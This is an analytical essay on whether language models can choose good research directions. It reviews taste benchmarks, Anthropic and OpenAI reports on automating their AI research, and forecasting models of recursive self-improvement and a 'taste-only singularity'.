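Baig, Joren and Benton built *TASTE* around research proposals that nobody had carried out, so a model could not have memorised their results. They started with 93 proposals that full-time safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why a model's defences score well on tests but fail against new attacks. It then wrote new proposals for 45 of these questions, and three per question were kept.

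Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the answers to each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues in the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and to 83% when that researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart.

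Only 18 comparisons passed both filters, so Baig, Joren and Benton also paired proposals that answered different questions. This gave them 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Anthropic explains on its alignment blog that the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree because they often disagree about work that is hard to verify. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it tests whether models match confident opinions about clear cases, and these researchers had no shared view on a typical pair of proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

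Of the 19 models, Fable 5 came closest to the experts, with 60%, and the rest were within the range of chance. A score on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would get about 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead could be luck. One reason to think otherwise is that longer reasoning raised its score from 48% to 60%, and raised it by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in that comparison improved in both formats.

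Some of the gap between models and experts has little to do with taste. Everyone was told not to judge a proposal by how well it answered its question, but the models did so in 42% of their written justifications for pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Language models had also selected the proposals, partly by keeping the ones they rated highest, so the remaining differences were probably ones that models are bad at seeing. A random mixture of good and bad proposals might have been easier for them. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently had no web search. Both the people and the model might do better with more time.

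The recorded discussions give some idea of how much good judgment depends on knowing outcomes. Baig, Joren and Benton used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 23% of cases, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A better record of outcomes would help with both. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is partly a question of value that no list of results can answer. Misreadings, unclear writing and unsorted reasons made up the rest. The categories are rough, since two people who disagree about whether a project is tractable may be disagreeing about what will work. But the results suggest that researchers in one field differ about what will happen at least as often as about what matters.

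In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged separately which study design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach more about something important. GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. The designs of almost every leading model since January 2026 beat Snyder's, but the models' questions still mostly lost.

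The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good, and Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target in such a field. But the models' questions won less than half the time, and they would have won about half if every grader had chosen at random. This suggests that the graders share some standard, unless the AI graders alone account for the result.

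A model's choice of what to pursue next can also be compared with the choice of the people who did the research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on 80 questions drawn from 19 machine-learning papers that appeared after the models' stated cutoffs. Each question described a project's goal and results and offered two next directions, one recommended by the project's own researchers and one taken from the future plans of a similar paper. In one example, a project had trained a model to search biomedical papers. Its researchers wanted to give the model tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let experts approve or redirect its decisions.

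Models saw each question with the options in both orders and got credit only if they picked the authors' direction both times. They did this on 45.0% to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ten people, who saw each question in one order and answered only some of them, picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. If the models' inconsistent answers count as half right, which is how they would score on average with one random order, their range becomes roughly 55% to 75%. By this standard, models do about as well as people.

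Agreement with the authors is a weak standard, though. In 64 of the 80 questions, the authors' direction was closer in wording to the project description, so a program that picked the closer option would have scored 80%, more than any model. Authors tend to recommend something near what they have just done, and predicting that takes little judgment. On 24 questions, at least four models preferred the other direction whichever option came first, and when Trehan and Chopra asked them to predict what the authors would choose, they mostly gave the same answers. Several of these shared preferences were for scaling a method up or applying it more widely. Since nobody pursued both options, we can't tell whether the models or the authors were right.

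### What the field did next

A commenter on *TastyBench* suggested giving a model the state of a subfield at its knowledge cutoff, asking it for about five research topics, and comparing its suggestions with what people published next. Three benchmarks now work roughly this way.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 model-written ideas by the citations and venues of the later papers each one resembled. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked for up to five ideas on each of 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly dates, 624 sets in all. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong and colleagues) compared more than 90,000 agent-written proposals in four areas of AI research with the papers published in those areas in 2026.

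All three limited what the models could read while working, but not what they had already read in training.

| Benchmark | Literature the models could use | Papers they had to anticipate | Could the training text include those papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Before June 2023 | June 2023 to December 2025 | Yes, the first six months |
| Li and colleagues | Up to monthly dates from July 2024 to June 2025 | About the next four months | GPT-4.1: no, by its stated cutoff. Qwen2.5: only the earliest. Qwen3.5: probably most |
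| Zhong and colleagues | Up to the end of 2025 | January to August 2026 | Two models: no. Four models: possibly |

Llama 3.3, the model Jiang used, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, six months after the start of the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang mistakenly calls those six months a safety margin, but the model may have seen papers from them in training. One of the successes Jiang describes is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method with 1,397 citations that came out in August 2023. Papers from those six months have also had the longest time to collect citations, so they can raise the scores a great deal.

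Jiang's main comparison is less exposed to this problem because both sides used the same model. Ideas the model wrote after looking up earlier papers scored 0.297 on average, compared with 0.119 for ideas it wrote without them. But reading the papers that led up to a discovery may still have reminded the model of the discovery.

Li and colleagues show that a score can also mislead by rewarding vague ideas. When GPT-4.1 worked from a short summary of recent papers, at least one of its ideas matched a later paper in 76% of the sets. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95%, but its ideas were much vaguer. A judge that saw only the ideas rated their breadth at 6.5 out of 12, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across the models in that check, the broadest ideas matched later papers about twice as often as the narrowest. A prediction that researchers will make chatbots more reliable, for example,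 is bound to come true but gives nobody a reason to start a project. Li and colleagues can't say how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from vagueness, because the two models' ideas hardly overlap in breadth.

Zhong and colleagues guard against this by splitting each idea into parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and giving more weight to parts that rarely match. If a fraction *p* of the 2026 papers share a part with another 2026 paper, that part's weight is −log₂ *p*. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers share their problem with another and 4% share their approach, so the problem gets a weight of about 1.8 and the approach about 4.6. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

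Hindsight can't explain much of this, because the four newer models, which might have read some of the papers, reached 14% of the human level on ideas, while the two models from before 2026 reached about 26%. But the comparison with people puts the agents at a disadvantage. People writing in 2026 could read one another's new work and react to that year's events, so foresight alone couldn't reach the full human level.

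The conclusion that models find a community's directions more easily than its approaches rests partly on how widely the agents spread. Agents with assigned topics did cover most of the community's tasks and methods, but the finer breakdown that Zhong and colleagues give for two models supports the conclusion less clearly. Averaged over the four areas and four ways of instructing the agents, Llama 4 Scout reached about a quarter of the human level on problems and a third on approaches, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 9% and 5%. So both models rarely arrived at the specific problems that people went on to study, and only DeepSeek did relatively worse on approaches. This matters for choosing directions because someone can work on a popular topic and still pick a problem there that nobody else finds worthwhile.

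Matching the field isn't obviously a sign of taste. Jiang acknowledges that the score favours conformity. A forecaster in 2000 would have scored well by proposing more work on support-vector machines and badly by proposing neural networks. This bias also undermines one of Jiang's findings, that ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers. He takes this as a sign that the model overrates ideas that merely sound new, but a truly new idea would also fail to match later papers.

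Zhong and colleagues tested this objection by asking 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. Reviewers gave the proposals that matched no paper the lowest marks for expected success, 47 out of 100, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper and about 71 for the human papers. This is evidence that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker rather than overlooked opportunities. But reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, against 39% of the papers, so many probably guessed the source. The ideas in the human papers had also survived the work of being turned into a publication, and the proposals had not been through that process.

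The result seems to contradict Hall and Myers, whose graders preferred the models' designs to Snyder's. Much of the difference may be because Zhong and colleagues tested several small or inexpensive models, while Hall and Myers included the strongest from two companies. The design of an election study can also be judged largely on paper, while new ways of training neural networks often look sensible but fail when tested.

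### What gets cited

*TastyBench* uses citations to measure what its developers call strategic taste, the ability to choose which problems to pursue. They collected 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models with rewards to reason better. For each paper, they fitted a line, *C* = *a* + *bt*, to its total citations *C* after *t* months, over its first 15 months. The slope *b* is the paper's citation velocity. Models read descriptions of two papers' ideas at a time, without results, and recommended one. The developers turned these choices into a ranking of the papers and compared it with their ranking by citation velocity.

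Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when explicitly told to pick the idea that would gain citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking when the model was given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

These models came out in 2025, so they had probably been trained on much of the later work that builds on these papers, yet they still failed. The untrained models in the study by Tong and colleagues did better, at about 70%, but they were given the abstracts. The *TastyBench* papers were also hard to tell apart, because they covered one narrow subject and each had at least 20 citations. With only 38 papers, a random ranking would typically have a correlation about 0.16 above or below zero, so the test could easily miss a modest ability.

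The developers themselves have doubts about the measure. Citation velocity may reflect a team's computing budget or reputation, and it closely followed total citations. The test includes only published papers whose experiments succeeded, so it can't show whether a model recognises a bad idea. Nobody has measured how well people do on it. The developers therefore claim only that the models don't have superhuman taste, which is about as much as the results support. Citation velocity also favours techniques that other researchers can pick up quickly, but a good choice of problem often takes much longer to prove useful.

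### How the work turned out

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that compared models' suggested next steps with researchers' choices. The company searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

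The sessions were private, so the models could not have read in public text how the sessions ended. The judge graded the answers with hindsight, which is fair as long as the person or model answering has none.

But Anthropic chose moments when it already knew the human had gone wrong, and says the comparison is not like-for-like. Suppose two equally skilled researchers each choose a good next step 64% of the time, and one's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. If we look only at the moments when one chose badly, the other will have chosen well in 64% of them and will seem better. Reversing the roles would give the opposite result.

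Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, more than about two thirds of the moments would have to be detours for the judge to prefer its suggestions more than half the time (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Few researchers go wrong that often. Neither set includes ordinary moments, when the human's step was neither a mistake nor especially good, so we don't know how often the judge would prefer the model's suggestions in a typical working day. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model faced the same moments.

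The judge also knew how the human's choice had turned out but not how the model's would have. A suggestion can look better than a known mistake only because nobody has tried it and found its problems. And these sessions began with a problem that someone had already chosen, so they test when to abandon an approach, which is part of setting direction, but not which problem to take on.

### A test that could settle it

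Models that were more likely to have hindsight did not do better in these studies. In *IdeaTaste*, the newer models matched fewer human ideas than the older ones. Qwen3.5, the model in Li and colleagues' study most likely to have read the target papers, did worse than GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5. This is only weak evidence against the idea that choosing a direction comes down to knowing what worked. The newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, and a model may know outcomes without using them.

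The weak point in all of these studies is what they count as the right answer. Experts barely agree before filtering, authors recommend the nearest next step, fields follow fashions, and citations reward speed. The best fix would be to carry out competing proposals and compare the results. *TASTE* already has 50 suitable proposals, each meant to take two fellows about four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month per fellow. Running them all would take about 400 fellow-months and up to about $6 million of computing, which is a lot for a benchmark but little for a large AI company. The organisers would have to assign fellows at random, so that the proposals experts liked didn't also get the best people.

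Researchers who had not seen the earlier scores would then judge the finished projects and their results. If they still agreed only about half the time, there would be no shared idea of a good direction for a model to learn. If they agreed much more often, the organisers could check who had predicted their verdicts. They should compare the experts and the models with a simple rule that uses only the record, such as choosing the proposal most like recent projects that succeeded. If the rule did as well as the experts, choosing a direction would be mostly a matter of knowing what worked, at least for projects of this size. If the experts clearly beat it, they would be using information that is not in the record. Fifty proposals make only 25 separate pairs, which gives a standard error of 10 points. That is enough to distinguish judges who are right 77% of the time from guessing, but not a model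 that is right 60% of the time.

Results from four-month projects are weak evidence of how well models can choose research directions that take ten years. Testing this would also require funding some of the directions that people and models had advised against.

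## What follows for claims about automating research direction

People who say that AI can do research may mean that a model can find good methods for problems others have already solved, choose good experiments on a new problem with a given measure of success, or set research directions. These claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds good methods for solved problems | It recommends attention for a translation system | A demonstration is enough, unless someone wants to infer judgment. Then the ideas must be newer than the model's training text |
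| The model selects experiments well on a new problem with a given measure | It lowers a small model's error within 40 hours of computing | Unpublished problems, experts with the same budget, and an ordinary tuning program for comparison |
| The model sets directions | It decides that a team should spend two years on translation | Competing directions that teams really carried out, including some the model advised against |

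A model that finds good methods for solved problems is useful for routine engineering, whether it remembered the methods or worked them out. The difference matters when someone uses that success to predict how the model will do on problems without a known answer. Apart from the tuning program, most of the table's evidence on selecting experiments comes from TasteVal. Nobody has evidence that models can set research directions. Arguments that AI will soon do so therefore combine evidence for easier claims with an assumption that success will carry over.

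### What the developers say

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that people have an advantage "for now" in research taste and judgment, such as choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. It also reported large gaps in Claude's judgment when choosing goals.

Claude does best when somebody else has chosen the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these speed-ups depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test sets a goal that anyone can check in minutes, so it supports a claim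 about selecting experiments but not one about choosing research directions.

Anthropic's most ambitious example is a project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing 97% of the gap would mean reaching 79.4%. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

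Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the agents chose better experiments or just ran more of them. TasteVal handles this better because it gives everyone the same computing budget.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says that setting this direction was their only meaningful role. It also says that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had scored close to the maximum, so the scoring rules people wrote may be partly to blame. Finding a small problem whose solution still works at full scale is a large part of setting a direction, and even the people may not have managed it here.

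Anthropic anticipates the objection that choosing problems matters most. It replies that new paradigms such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. This shows that a lot of work happens between the big decisions, but not how much those decisions matter. If a company spends three years scaling up the wrong design, good repairs won't recover most of that time. Someone also has to decide which fault to fix and when to stop scaling.

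Anthropic also offers a more optimistic reading, that taste might be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Its evidence is the 129 research sessions in which newer models suggested better next steps than older ones did. But models have far fewer examples of research directions to learn from than of jokes, and the results of a research direction take years to arrive, while a listener reacts to a joke at once.

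In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale that, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while AI does most of the work. AI would identify the problem itself only at AL5, and Anthropic found no work at that level.

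Whoever gives that instruction has already decided what is worth doing. Claude could lead all the work at AL4 while people chose every direction, so we can learn almost nothing about who sets directions from the rise to 26%. If the ratings are accurate, the rise is good evidence of how much of the remaining work people have handed over.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic produced the ratings by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and organising them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate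 AI's work. The sample may also underrepresent good judgment about research direction, because a wise decision not to start a project would leave few tasks in the work records.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly reports that people still choose what the company works on and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

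OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This fits the company's statement, although the amount of text may understate planning, since a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for one. The frequency of human intervention is stronger evidence. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers who have to correct agents on tasks of that length are unlikely to let them plan a year's work.

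These are the companies' own figures, and few outsiders can check them. A company might overstate automation to impress investors or understate it to reassure regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

### How forecasts turn taste into speed

Without better evidence about research directions, forecasters treat taste as a number and estimate how fast it grows. The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, simulates how AI companies might automate their own research. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes a sequence in which AI takes over all coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, then improves itself without human researchers. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model's definition of taste includes setting research directions.

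In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run in a given time. Let *S* be software efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to reach the same ability. It grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × research effort,

where *β* measures how much harder research becomes as *S* rises. Suppose the amount of computing and the speed of coding stay fixed, and taste doubles *m* times whenever *S* doubles. Research effort is then proportional to *S*^*m*, and the percentage growth of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*).

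A *taste-only singularity* is a series of ever faster doublings that comes from better taste alone, with no improvement in coding and no extra computing. It happens when *m* is larger than *β*. If *m* is 1.2 and *β* is 1, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the infinite series would take less than four years, so some physical limit would end it. If *m* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

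Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast taste improves. Kokotajlo estimated that it doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to measure general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025, and they replaced the 8-point estimate in the model with that rate. This raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Superintelligence here means a system whose lead over the best humans, on nearly every mental task, is twice their lead over the median professional.

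Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that:

- the recent rate continues for as long as the forecast runs
- taste improves as fast in large laboratories, which run many big experiments in parallel, as on eight tasks with one processor and quick scoring
- the parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, including choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it does
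- Kokotajlo's other estimates, from August 2026, are right.

Even if all of these hold, the measured rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original estimate of 8. TasteVal's result makes a faster rate more likely but is still consistent with the old estimate.

The assumption about choosing problems matters even more. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of experiment selection and direction-setting, so that each counts equally. If experiment selection doubles every 4.6 points and direction-setting doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo's estimate, so the same measurement would lower the probability of a singularity. The equal weights are arbitrary, but with any substantial weight on direction-setting, the jump to 88% depends on how fast direction-setting improves, which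 nobody has measured.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. For this acceleration to sustain itself, that increase in the index must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

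To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being 4 times as productive with Claude. They compare a newer Claude model with one from February 2025, when such tools gave engineers little measurable help. The newer model scores 16 points higher, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that each point now raises productivity more than it used to.

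Their calculation covers only AI's help as extra research labour. They mention a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could hold research back, but leave a proper treatment of taste to future work. They also warn that progress might accelerate only in abilities that are easy to check, such as optimising code, and not in vaguer ones like taste. TasteVal would be a poor way to detect this, because it measures the kind of ability that would improve faster.

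Jaffe and Sherburn add taste to this calculation. A doubling every 4.6 points makes the computing spent on experiments about 15% more productive for each point. Under their assumptions, progress sustains itself if

0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + *γ* × (share spent on AI researchers) > 0.154,

where both shares are fractions of research spending and *γ* is how much more work the AI researchers get out of the same computing for each extra point. Cunningham and colleagues put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. If a laboratory splits its spending evenly between experiments and AI researchers, and *γ* is 0.2, the total is 0.18, which is enough. If a third of the money goes to people, a third to experiments and a third to AI researchers, the total is 0.12. Even with *γ* at 0.3 it just falls short.

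The result therefore depends on how little a laboratory spends on people. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that it spends nothing on them and AI directs every experiment. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress can sustain itself only when *γ* is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that the original calculation doesn't already count better taste as part of the extra labour. If engineers reported being more productive partly because Claude suggested better experiments, adding taste separately counts that gain twice.

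### If taste is condensed outcomes

If taste is mostly a record of what worked, a company can train it into a model using its own experiment logs, and the companies with the most logs have an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A company that runs that many experiments builds up a large record of outcomes. If it trained a public model on that record, competitors could buy some of its taste, so it would have a reason to keep that model for itself.

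A newcomer would have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Jaffe and Sherburn price one H100, a powerful AI processor, at $2.50 an hour. At that price, ten thousand experiments would cost $100,000 if each used one processor for four hours, and $600 million if each used a thousand processors for a day. Taste learned from the cheaper experiments could easily undervalue ideas that help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that training methods have improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest.

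Because old results lose value, a company has to keep running new experiments to maintain its taste. This is a problem for the taste-only singularity. Suppose a company can run 10,000 experiments a year, and a result loses half its value each time software efficiency doubles. If a doubling takes a year, the company's record is never worth more than 20,000 fresh results. If progress speeds up and a doubling takes six months, the limit falls to 10,000. On the outcome view, faster progress lowers the value of the taste that produces it, and a company with a fixed amount of computing can't make up the loss by running more experiments of the same size.

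A taste-only singularity could still happen if better models learned much more from each result, or if more efficient software let each experiment use less compute. There is some room for models to learn more from each result, since Opus 5.0 got a higher multiplier on TasteVal just by reasoning for longer. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* notes that the speed of AI researchers, the number of copies and how well they coordinate also drive progress, so gains in taste could help the combined effect cross a threshold that taste alone would not.

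The outcome view also gives companies less reason to expect a model to learn from their logs how to set research direction. A company that runs ten thousand experiments a year may change direction only a few times, and its logs never show what would have happened if it had chosen a different direction.

### If people must choose the directions

If taste is more than a record of outcomes and models can't acquire the rest, people have to keep choosing directions, and their share of the work limits the gain. Anthropic mentions the relevant rule, *Amdahl's law*, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. If people do a share *h* of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

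1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With 5% of the work left to people, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times, however fast the AI becomes. Anthropic itself speaks of a "single-digit fraction" of work that is direction-setting, which allows a wide range:

| Share left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| 9% | 6 | 10 | 11 |

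With 5% of the work left to people, the whole process can speed up at most 20-fold, which would fit a year's work into less than three weeks. This limit matters for Anthropic's argument that progress would compound even if Claude never gained good taste. Making the AI ten times faster, from 10 to 100 times human speed, would speed up the whole process only 2.4 times. For the gains to keep compounding, the human share would have to keep shrinking, so models would have to take over some of the work that Anthropic's argument leaves to people.

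The bound could be too generous because it assumes that people spend as long on each decision as before, while faster research also gives them more to decide. Anthropic says its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and that reviewing code has become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In the example where people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, people's decisions would take up 84% of a project's time.

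The bound could also be too strict, because a company could let the model choose directions even if it chooses badly. Suppose a model does everything 100 times as fast as people, but its directions yield only 30% as much as theirs. Research would go 30 times as fast, compared with 17 times if the company waited for people to choose directions. A company under pressure from competitors might let its models set directions well before they were good at it.

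Running 100 times as many experiments only makes sense when labour is what limits research. If the company is short of computing power, it can't run that many, and each experiment on a poor direction uses computing power that a better one could have used. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that staff would have to work about 5 times as fast for overall progress to double. The AI Futures Model suggests about 8 times, and Anthropic's own estimate implies much more. If any of these is right, a 20-fold speed-up in labour would bring far less than 20 times the progress, and good taste would be worth more than the speed.

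### From hindsight to direction-setting, and back

Suppose a company reports that its model, shown the state of machine translation in early 2017, recommended dropping recurrence, and that it was also right about nine other famous turning points. This would be little evidence that the model could choose the company's next direction. Say we thought beforehand there was a 30% chance that it could. A model with that ability would pass such a test perhaps 95% of the time, but a model without it would still pass perhaps 90% of the time, because its training data covers what happened. Passing therefore raises our estimate only from 30% to 31%.

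If the turning points were hidden from the model, as they would be on unpublished problems, a model without the ability might pass only 30% of the time and a model with it 80%. Passing would raise our estimate that the model has the ability to 53%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them.

Evidence that a model had read the answers to a test also doesn't show that it lacks judgment, though critics sometimes draw that conclusion. A model that remembers the Transformer's success might have recommended it without knowing how it turned out, and a contaminated test can't rule that out. If the outcome view is right, a model needs to know how past ideas turned out before it can judge new ones, so having that knowledge is not evidence that it judges new ones badly.

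Knowing the research record isn't enough. GPT-4.1 had read a great deal of research, but it reliably picked winners among newer ideas only after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 labelled outcomes. Nobody has 6,000 labelled research directions, so a company that wanted to train a model to set directions this way would have to train it on much smaller choices, such as which of two short projects to fund, and hope the skill carried over to larger ones.

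We would learn more from a model failing a test that allows hindsight than from a model passing it. With the same invented numbers, a failure would lower our estimate from 30% to 18%. *TastyBench* tried three models on a test of this kind, and they did badly. That is a reason to doubt that they could choose research directions in the one subject it covered, but only a weak reason to expect later models to fail.
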